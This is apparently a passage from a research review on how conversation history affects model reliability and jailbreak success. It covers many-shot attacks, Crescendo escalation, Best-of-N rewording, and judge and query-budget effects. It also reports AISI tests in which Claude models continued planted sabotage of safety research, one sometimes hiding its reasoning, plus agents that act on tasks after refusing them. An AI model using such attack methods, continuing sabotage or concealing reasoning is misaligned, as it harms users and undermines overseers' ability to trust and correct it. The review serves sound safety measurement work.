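Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repair the account by making evidence grow in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. If the power is one half, four times as many examples carry only twice the evidence. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with yes/no questions about traits such as narcissism. They also used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a trait. On the Bayesian reading,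 steering changes the starting odds, so it should shift the S-shaped curve along the axis, and it did. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The held-out data were other steering strengths, though, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the formula would extrapolate from short histories to longer ones.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test extrapolation, on small models that they trained on artificial data. Their formula keeps a constant factor per example and makes the predicted probability a weighted average,

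P(n) = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻, with w/(1 − w) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻)(P⁺/P⁻)^(kn).

Here P⁺ is the probability of the next example if the text is of the demonstrated kind, and P⁻ is the probability if it isn't. The ratio ρ⁺/ρ⁻ is the starting odds, and k measures how much the model learns from each example. When four formulas were fitted to the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, this one had the smallest error and the power law had the second smallest.

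On seven real models from the Llama and Gemma families, that advantage disappeared. The average errors of all four formulas lay between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that Bayesian updating is compatible with what the models do. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether a model is weighing evidence, because formulas without a Bayesian interpretation fit about as well. Anil and colleagues derive a power law from a much simpler mechanism, in which one component of the network averages information over all the examples and the random error in that average shrinks as the number of examples grows.

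The Bayesian fits still help describe what training does. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The training lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the weight w close to 1. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues saw in Claude, where training raised C and left α unchanged.

### The content of the examples and the length of the text

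A history with 205 harmful exchanges contains more harmful replies than a history with one, and it is also much longer. One result from Anil and colleagues suggests that length alone wasn't enough to make Claude 2.0 fail. The model did not answer requests about deception when all the examples were about discrimination, but it did when they came from every category except deception.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with newer open models, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They filled histories of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) and then asked one of 50 plainly harmful questions. Success depended mainly on the total length of the history, and it made little difference whether the same space held 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones,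 and in the Llama models they worked better. So did one harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times, and even "lorem ipsum" filler text. Mixing topics brought no consistent benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest that their result on mixing topics may differ from that of Anil and colleagues because their own examples came from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.

Every prompt in these comparisons opened with a malicious role-play instruction, which is itself an attack. Under a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the history approached its maximum length. The filler experiments therefore show that a long text can reduce a model's resistance to an attack it has already received, but they are weaker evidence about long, innocent conversations. Attack success also didn't rise steadily with length. Under the malicious instructions, it peaked at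 around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and recovered only near the maximum length.

A history of harmless answers could be some evidence that the assistant always answers. Meaningless filler is no evidence about the assistant, so the Bayesian account needs a separate effect of length to explain the filler's effect. Another test also supports two mechanisms. Before instruction training, harmful examples made Llama 3.1 8B fail and harmless ones didn't, as the Bayesian account predicts. After training, harmful examples were less effective than before and harmless ones were more effective. Meta reports training this generation of Llama against many-shot attacks, which may have made the model less susceptible to harmful examples without making its refusals more reliable on long inputs.

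The distinction matters for the per-conversation rate, which depends only on turns that follow a clean history. Harmful replies in the history affect how often the model fails again, whereas a length effect also raises the hazard after a clean history. An experiment meant to inform forecasts should therefore compare a history of failures with both an empty history and a clean one of equal length.

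*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) calls the many-shot effect general to sufficiently large models with long enough inputs, because it appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. That is reasonable for the models of the time, but the measurements here come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the Llama 3.1 results suggest that the most effective kind of history can change between generations. Specific counts, such as 128 examples for near-certain failure, shouldn't be used to forecast how a current model will behave.

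### Whether narrow examples spread

A history of bad behaviour in one area might also lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. The clearest evidence for a similar effect comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect advice from a single domain. The model then misbehaved across a wide range of unrelated questions, slightly more so when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious.

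This kind of spread can be easy to miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mix of good data and bad security advice seemed well behaved on standard questions. But when the same questions ended with a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of bad advice in the training data.

Neither result shows that a few dozen bad replies in a conversation would do the same. Examples in a history don't change the model's weights, and their effect ends when the history is cleared. The test by Anil and colleagues that used only discrimination examples is closer to the question, and in that test the behaviour did not spread even to another kind of harmful request. The test covered only one older model and one pair of topics, so it gives limited reason to doubt that narrow examples generalise widely.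 The work on conditional misalignment is a reason to check for such generalisation with questions that resemble the bad examples as well as unrelated ones.

### Invented exchanges and real conversations

In a real conversation, the model wrote the earlier replies itself. Some recent models can sometimes tell when they didn't write a reply in their history, so inserted replies may affect them differently. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, chose harmless either/or questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent or blockbuster games. They inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned its own text.

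Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, as in many-shot prompting, Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 28% of trials while still accepting the turn as its own. In another 4%, it denied that the turn was its own but followed it anyway. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also argues that models with post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, recognise their own output and react to it.

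Invented histories may therefore understate how strongly a model follows its own past replies, since it sometimes drifts back from positions it would not have taken. The size of this bias is hard to judge because the cues that reveal inserted text are partly accidental. In one test by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, hidden formatting tags left by the testing software helped reveal the insertions. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most of its own successful coding work as not its own.

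A larger difference between invented and real histories works in the opposite direction. The many-shot curves give the probability of a failure once the history is full of failures, but in a real conversation the model has to produce those earlier failures itself. Claude 2.0 gave a harmful reply to about one deception request in 256 when its history held between one and four examples. If the rate was the same with no examples, four such replies in a row would occur in about one conversation in four billion. Such runs would be more common on topics where a model is unusually weak, but a conversation with 128 harmful replies would still be very unlikely unless somebody wrote it.

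A user can write a history of invented examples if the service allows it. A many-shot prompt sent through an API is a single query with no earlier conversation, so its risk belongs to the tail of dangerous single queries that Jones and colleagues try to forecast. When Anil and colleagues ran their tests, the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert invented replies, so an attacker there would have had to disguise the dialogue inside a message.

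## Experiments that alter a model's record of its own work

In ordinary long tasks, the record consists mostly of the model's own earlier answers and actions, so the mistakes in it are mostly the model's own and not bad behaviour that someone planted. Two theoretical arguments imply that such mistakes compound. Researchers have tested this prediction by editing the record, or by giving a model a record it didn't produce, and observing what the model does next.

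### Two arguments that errors compound

In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time.

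The formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every token and that the model can't recover from an error. Neither assumption fits language models well. Earlier words often leave little choice about the next one, so the risk is probably concentrated at a few tokens. A model can also correct a wrong intermediate step in the next sentence. The algebra is sound, but e must include only errors that the model never corrects, and nobody can infer that rate from how often the model picks a wrong word.

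The other argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that departs from the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. A self-driving car that drifts towards the edge of the road is no longer in one of those situations, and it may go on making mistakes until the end of the drive. A first mistake at step t of T can therefore lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps. Summing over every t gives at most about εT²/2 mistakes if the risk is the same at each step, and at most εT² in general. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, the first bound is about five mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to another.

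This ε is an average hazard, because it measures how often the learner errs when it has made no earlier mistakes. The share of runs containing any mistake is at most εT, or 10% here, however badly the learner behaves after its first mistake. The quadratic growth is in the number of failing steps.

It is also a worst case, since it allows for a learner that never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that the growth becomes linear if the expert also demonstrates what to do in situations the learner gets into, and if a single mistake does limited harm. Reinforcement learning gives language models some of the same practice, because it trains them on their own attempts, including their mistakes.

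Problems with other causes can also be mistaken for compounding error. Robots that copy human demonstrations often do better when they carry out several planned movements before looking again, which might be because fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this explanation in a simulated furniture task with two remedies for compounding error, more data and human corrections. Neither did much to shorten the best interval between looks, even when it raised the success rate. A more important reason seemed to be that the human's next move depended on earlier events that the robot could not see. Robots with a longer history had less need to act without looking.

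### Inserting errors into a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed their task so that every step would be easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, it is given a word and adds that word's value to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

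The score for a turn depends only on whether the model updates the total correctly. If it adds the right number to a total that was already wrong, the turn still counts as correct, so accuracy at turn 100 measures new mistakes, not errors carried over from earlier turns.

By editing the earlier answers, Sinha and colleagues separated two possible causes of a fall in accuracy, the length of the input and the errors in it. Any fall between turn 1 and turn 100 with an error-free record must come from length, and any difference at turn 100 between records with different shares of errors must come from the errors. Larger models handled length better, but their size did not protect them from self-conditioning. Even Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which had almost no trouble with an error-free record, became steadily less accurate as the share of errors rose.

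This is evidence of a causal effect because the experimenters chose how many errors each record contained, so the sums were no harder in the corrupted records. Random assignment in a drug trial works the same way.

A model that detected the corruption and returned to the true total would also score zero for that turn, because its answer would not follow from the previous one. But this can't explain much of the effect in ordinary models. Even the largest ones failed to add more than about six values at once without writing out their working, so they could hardly have recomputed a total from a hundred turns.

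However, Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Thinking models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may reward finishing the task over continuing the text in the same vein, or that it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier wrong answers.

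Prompting models to verify the previous total before adding to it helped only a little. The Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but their checks were so long that they ran out of room for text and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with a sliding window that kept only the latest few turns, and shorter windows helped more. The remedy suits this task because each turn requires only the latest total, but an agent that has to remember a restriction the user imposed an hour ago would lose it along with the errors.

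The evidence from Sinha and colleagues is much weaker outside arithmetic. They read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld. Nobody edited those histories, so an agent that repeats a useless search may be influenced by its earlier searches, or it may just be stuck on a hard task.

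### Carrying an error forward and making a new one

A single score per turn can hide which part of the work is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps with thinking turned off. At each step the model had to number a record, copy its code and add two integers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its answers stayed in its history.

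In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the numbering never went wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed below 0.5% per step, but the hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

This agrees with Sinha and colleagues that reliability can fall over a long run, but much of the rise seems to come from the task getting harder. Codes that recurred after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the run. The model also had more old codes to confuse with new ones, and its false alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. It did not get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Self-conditioning can't fully explain the rise either, because when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3%. That estimate rests on five late errors, but this kind of hazard determines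 the per-conversation rate.

Serval then edited the record by adding 10 to one of the model's own entry numbers around step 100 and letting the run continue. All 20 runs continued counting from the false number, and none had returned to the true count when checked about 16 to 20 steps later. In a second condition, every later message came with a reminder of the true count, and all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

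Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues use, the model made no mistakes after the edit because it correctly added one each time, but every entry was wrong compared with the true count. An old error can therefore make all the later output wrong without making the model more error-prone. This effect needs a different name from self-conditioning, and it has a different remedy. Restating the correct number stops a carried error from affecting later entries, but it does not correct a general tendency to err that a page of mistakes has encouraged.

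Harmless text could cause trouble as well. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each message, the previously flawless numbering failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter follow-up of 200 steps, it failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block and in none when an exact reminder accompanied the block every time. One reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received it, four recovered for the rest of the run, four recovered and later relapsed, and five never recovered. (One of the other two recovered only briefly, and one miscounted too close to the end to tell.)

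The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and few deployed agents would have such a program. The study also covers only one family of fairly small models, and its counter is about the simplest thing a model could be asked to track. The running total used by Sinha and colleagues went wrong within a few turns under conditions in which this counter stayed correct for hundreds.

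### Splitting one task over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) varies when a model learns the details of a task while keeping the task the same. The researchers split 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per turn. A second language model plays the user. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user runs out of facts.

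Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when models received the original instruction. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the arithmetic problems in their original form, 90% as a list and 71% over several turns.

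The split conversations don't isolate the effect of the model's earlier answers, since the model also lacks information in the early turns. One variant comes closer by having the user restate all the pieces in one message after the last piece, so the model has everything the list would have given it, plus the earlier conversation. Another variant has the user repeat all the earlier pieces at every turn. The table gives average scores on the programming, database, tool-call and arithmetic tasks.

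| How the model receives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces at once, as a list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The preceding conversation seems to lower GPT-4o's score by about 14 points (76.6% compared with 90.9%), even when the final message contains all the information. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early guesses. The models fill in missing details, commit to a full solution, and then build on it even when the facts turn out to be different.

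Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to produce the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. If each turn added the same small risk, the models would do much worse in eight-turn conversations than in two-turn ones.

Laban and colleagues also measured variability by running each conversation ten times. They call the 90th percentile of the scores "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". Going from one turn to several lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

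This division is less informative on tasks where answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 0 whenever two to eight of the ten runs succeed. A model whose chance of success dropped from 95% to 60% on every instruction would show almost no loss of aptitude and a very large rise in unreliability. The result does show that most instructions remained solvable, and that the same instruction could succeed in one run and fail in another. Fixed differences in difficulty between instructions can't produce that variation.

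Random sampling doesn't fully explain the unreliability in the split conversations. It was still around 30 points when both the model and the simulated user were set to pick the most probable token. At the same setting, it was 3 and 7 points for the two GPT-4o models when they received the whole instruction. Even then, commercial models don't always give the same output for the same input, and a slightly different first reply changes every later input.

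The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others, so thinking did not help here as it did with the running total. A thinking model can ignore its old totals and redo the sum, but in these conversations it first has to notice that it mistook some of its own guesses for the user's requirements. Reasoning models also write longer answers, which tend to contain more guesses.

### Whether newer models still get lost

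The closest follow-up, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), tested systems that look up documents before answering by spreading benchmark questions over a conversation. Most were still less accurate and less consistent over several turns than in a single turn. Some did worse as soon as the question was broken into conversational clues, which is a problem of wording. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance, so language models don't inevitably do much worse over several turns.

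Other tests on recent models are harder to interpret. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reran the split tasks with GPT-5-mini, but mainly on instances chosen because the model often failed them, so the accuracies don't measure the size of the effect. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real exchanges with patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 to 59 out of 100 between the opening question and the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups.

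In both tests, the follow-ups are different questions from the openers and may simply be harder. *ToolTurns* adds that its automated judge did not see tool results from earlier subtasks, so correct reuse of old information could look unsupported. Both results are consistent with the effect persisting in newer models, but neither test compares the same question with and without a history, as Laban and colleagues did.

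### Taking over a run that has already gone wrong

Making arithmetic errors because of earlier ones is very different from misconduct. To test whether misconduct also perpetuates itself, researchers have given agents a record in which it has already begun.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. On their own, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The newer models then took over one of the runs in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1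 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

Part of this drift resembles the errors carried forward in the ledger. The drift score depends on the whole portfolio, including shares the previous agent bought. In a related test, many models put new money into the right companies but never sold the wrong shares they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also did worse when the prompt did not state explicitly that existing holdings counted toward the budget. Some of the measured drift is therefore a failure to sell inherited shares, which is less worrying than adopting the previous agent's goal.

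Menon and colleagues also tested models on records of their own behaviour. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with thinking usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The earlier steps were correct when the model took them, so a record doesn't have to contain mistakes to influence what a model does next.

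*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four Claude models in the role of a research agent inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then had a separate model write the beginnings of sabotage attempts, including the reasoning, and let the tested models carry on from there. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output hid what its reasoning had revealed about the sabotage.

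A bad record can lead to safety failures as well as arithmetic slips, but the strength of the effect varies with the model and the kind of failure. All 20 of Serval's runs kept a false count, and several models kept following someone else's investment policy, but at least 93% of sabotage attempts were not actively continued by the model that took over. The low sabotage figures should be read with some caution, because all the models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when asked, and may have behaved better for that reason.

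When an agent works alone, the continuation rate affects how much damage follows once sabotage has begun, but not the share of runs that contain sabotage. It does raise that share when one model takes over unfinished work from another, or when an outsider can write to the record. AISI points out that such handovers between models could well happen in a laboratory that uses several models.

### When a refusal makes the next one likelier

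The same pull towards consistency could make a model safer if its record contains refusals. Simhi and colleagues found that refusals tend to follow refusals, though similar neighbouring questions may explain much of that. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites a study of multilingual attacks by Singhania and colleagues, in which the attacks' success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. This is also a correlation, and a model that refuses a request at the start would probably have refused it later anyway.

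Inserted refusals give cleaner evidence. Their effect can be small, as it was when Anil and colleagues put refusals before a many-shot prompt.

Jordan ran an experiment with refusals that the models produced themselves. The technique comes from a finding in social psychology that people who have just turned down a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. The smaller request was one of 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a real institution, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves a given criticism. The larger request was for a ranking of every such institution, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. The table shows how often five of the nine models answered the smaller question.

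| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question on the same topic | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

For Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, the earlier refusal made the next refusal much less likely. The last three models complied less after a refused request, but a harmless question that the model was expected to answer (middle column) reduced compliance at least as much. In these models, having any earlier exchange on the topic seems to matter more than having refused.

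The middle column also shows that a rate measured in a single-turn test can be wrong by the second turn. Adding one ordinary question and answer to the history, with no failure or manipulation, reduced the share of these requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered from a quarter to almost none, so the single-turn rate would be too high.

The questions are all of one unusual kind, and answering them poses little danger. Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused. Many of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Retreating from a larger request did not significantly raise compliance in any of the six models tested, and it lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13 points.

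An agent may still act on a request after refusing it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that recognise a malicious task, refuse it in writing, and at later steps start inspecting files or changing the system anyway. The loop doesn't stop at the refusal. It keeps prompting the model for a next action, and each of those turns is another chance for the model to act on the task. A test that checked only the first reply would record these runs as safe.

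## Adaptive attackers compared with repeated independent attempts

Each further turn also gives another chance to an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues left such attackers out of their forecasts.

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack gets a reply that a judge accepts as meeting the goal. Multi-turn attacks usually have higher success rates than single-turn attacks. This may be because the conversation history weakens the model's refusals, or because the attacker makes more attempts.

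The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If extra attempts account for the difference, a tester can measure how often the model fails on each goal with an empty history and use that to calculate the failure rate over repeated attempts. If the history weakens refusals, the chance of failure on the next turn rises during the conversation, and single-turn testing won't detect the increase.

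### Crescendo and gradual escalation

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions about a subject, then asks for slightly more in each message, building on what the model has just written. No single message has to look alarming, but the model eventually produces something it would have refused if asked directly.

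*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the original results as success rates of 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro for tasks from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Those models are now several generations old. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar contrast. People who attacked over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of goals, against defences for which automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates in the single digits. The comparison changes both the attacker, from a program to a person, and the number of turns, so we can't tell from it which change mattered.

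Even with the same attacker, a conversation adds both a history and more replies that the attacker can learn from. An attacker who opened a new conversation for every attempt could also learn from each reply.

### Best-of-N sampling

The method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) is a useful comparison for adaptive attacks. It makes random superficial changes to a request, sends each version to the model separately, and stops at the first harmful reply. N is the number of versions. The attempts for a given request are independent because no version is based on the reply to another.

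*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) puts the method's highest success rate at 89%. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in the versions that worked, but found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request. Models shown successful and unsuccessful versions did not identify a difference either. We would expect these results if success depended mostly on luck and the number of tries.

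An attacker may not need to change the wording of a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small and old open model, without any conversation history or adaptation. With one reply per request, the model appeared to refuse reliably, and none of the three automated judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, one judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted a success for half of the requests. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per reply, we would expect both results, because 50 single replies would probably include no successes, while 100 replies per request would produce at least one success for about half of the requests.

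Repeating a request helps an attacker only if the replies can differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation must come from randomness in the prompt, the model or its defences. A fixed prompt sent to a system that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt, however many times the attacker sends it. As a simple check, the paper recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by N.

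### When five turns look like five tries

AutoAdv is an automated attack in which one language model writes requests to another. When an attempt fails, the attacking model examines the reply and writes a new request in the same conversation. Reddy and colleagues report success on 35% of goals with one turn and 86% with up to five. If every goal had a 35% chance per try, five independent tries would succeed on 88% of them (1 − 0.65⁵). Continuing the conversation therefore appears to have helped no more than four extra independent tries would have.

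That conclusion depends on every goal being equally hard. Suppose attempts succeed 60% of the time on half the goals and 10% of the time on the other half. The single-turn rate is still 35%, but five independent tries succeed on 99% of the easy goals and 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. An observed rate of 86% would be 16 points higher than repetition can explain. If instead 35% of goals always succeeded and the rest never did, five tries would do no better than one, and repetition would explain none of the 51-point gap between 35% and 86%.

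This is the same effect of heterogeneity that lowers the per-conversation rate for a given average risk. Feng, Liu and colleagues give a formula for it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For large N, the share of goals that have succeeded within N independent tries is approximately

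1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many goals have a success probability close to zero, so the remaining goals give way slowly. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.65, the average is again 35%, but five tries succeed on 60% of goals and fifty tries on 82%. If all goals were equally hard, ten tries would already succeed on almost 99%.

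*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real Best-of-N results follow a clean power law like this one, but accepts that averaging over prompts with different success rates tends to produce such curves. The dispute doesn't affect the argument about AutoAdv, because differences between goals lower the prediction however they are distributed.

Repeated runs of fixed conversations suggest that the reduction can be large. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran existing sets of multi-turn attacks up to ten times each. For a set written by human testers, one judge rated 40.2% of the conversations successful against GPT-4.1-mini on one try, 50.0% within five tries and 55.7% within ten. If every conversation had the same chance of success, 92% would have succeeded within five. A beta distribution of chances with a similar spread and an average of 35% would give only about 44% within five.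 The gap was smaller for conversations built from templates and run against a small DeepSeek model, where success rose from 18.5% on one try to 48.9% within five, compared with 64% for equal chances.

The near match between 86% and 88% is therefore not evidence against an effect of history. A gap wouldn't be good evidence for one either, because AutoAdv's attacker improves its requests as it goes, and the improved requests might have worked just as well in new conversations. The history, which contained the model's own refusals, could even have made the attack less successful, as in some of Jordan's tests.

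### How much of the success is search

The query budget is the number of calls an attacker may make to the tested model per goal, including retries and restarts. It can be far larger than the number of turns in the final transcript. Some automated attacks discard a refused exchange and resume from an earlier point, so a successful five-turn conversation may have taken thirty calls.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much this matters. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in a common framework and ran them on the same 159 harmful goals. They ran each attack first in its original configuration, with up to 50 calls per goal, and then with at most 10 calls and no restarts. They also rescored the results, counting a success only if three different automated judges agreed. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-5.

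| Attack | Up to 50 calls, attack's own judge | Up to 10 calls, attack's own judge | Up to 50 calls, three judges agree | Up to 10 calls, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

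Chain of Attack lost 35 points under the smaller budget. It can repeatedly backtrack when a conversation is failing, so much of its original score came from searching through many conversations. Crescendo's rate barely changed. With both controls, Crescendo rose from last place to second on GPT-5 and came first on the other three models.

The judge mattered even more than the budget for two of the attacks. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% on the same conversations when all three judges had to agree. This rule probably removes many false successes, but it can also reject real ones, so the lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate.

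A lenient judge inflates an attack's score more when the attack makes more attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and its mistakes are independent. An attack that obtains one harmless reply per goal would score 2%, while one that obtains 50 would score 64%. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that choosing among many replies can amplify false positives. They therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection, and not only the judge's accuracy on single replies.

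It is also hard to know which judge to trust. On Song and colleagues' new conversations, one judge put the success rate against the DeepSeek model at 83% and another put it at 27%. In a sample that people checked, the first judge's labels matched theirs on 77% of replies and the second's on only 13%. But the first judge also marked as harmful 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of single-turn attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on Vicuna 7B, another old open model. The first succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, and the second succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both could obtain up to five replies, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. The change also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

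Zhang and colleagues show that reported success rates partly measure the amount of search, but all five of their attacks use several turns. Without a single-turn baseline, we can't tell from their comparison how much the conversation history contributes. Crescendo's success rate was stable, so calls beyond the tenth added little. Its first ten calls may have succeeded because of the history, the attacker's adaptation, or the number of calls.

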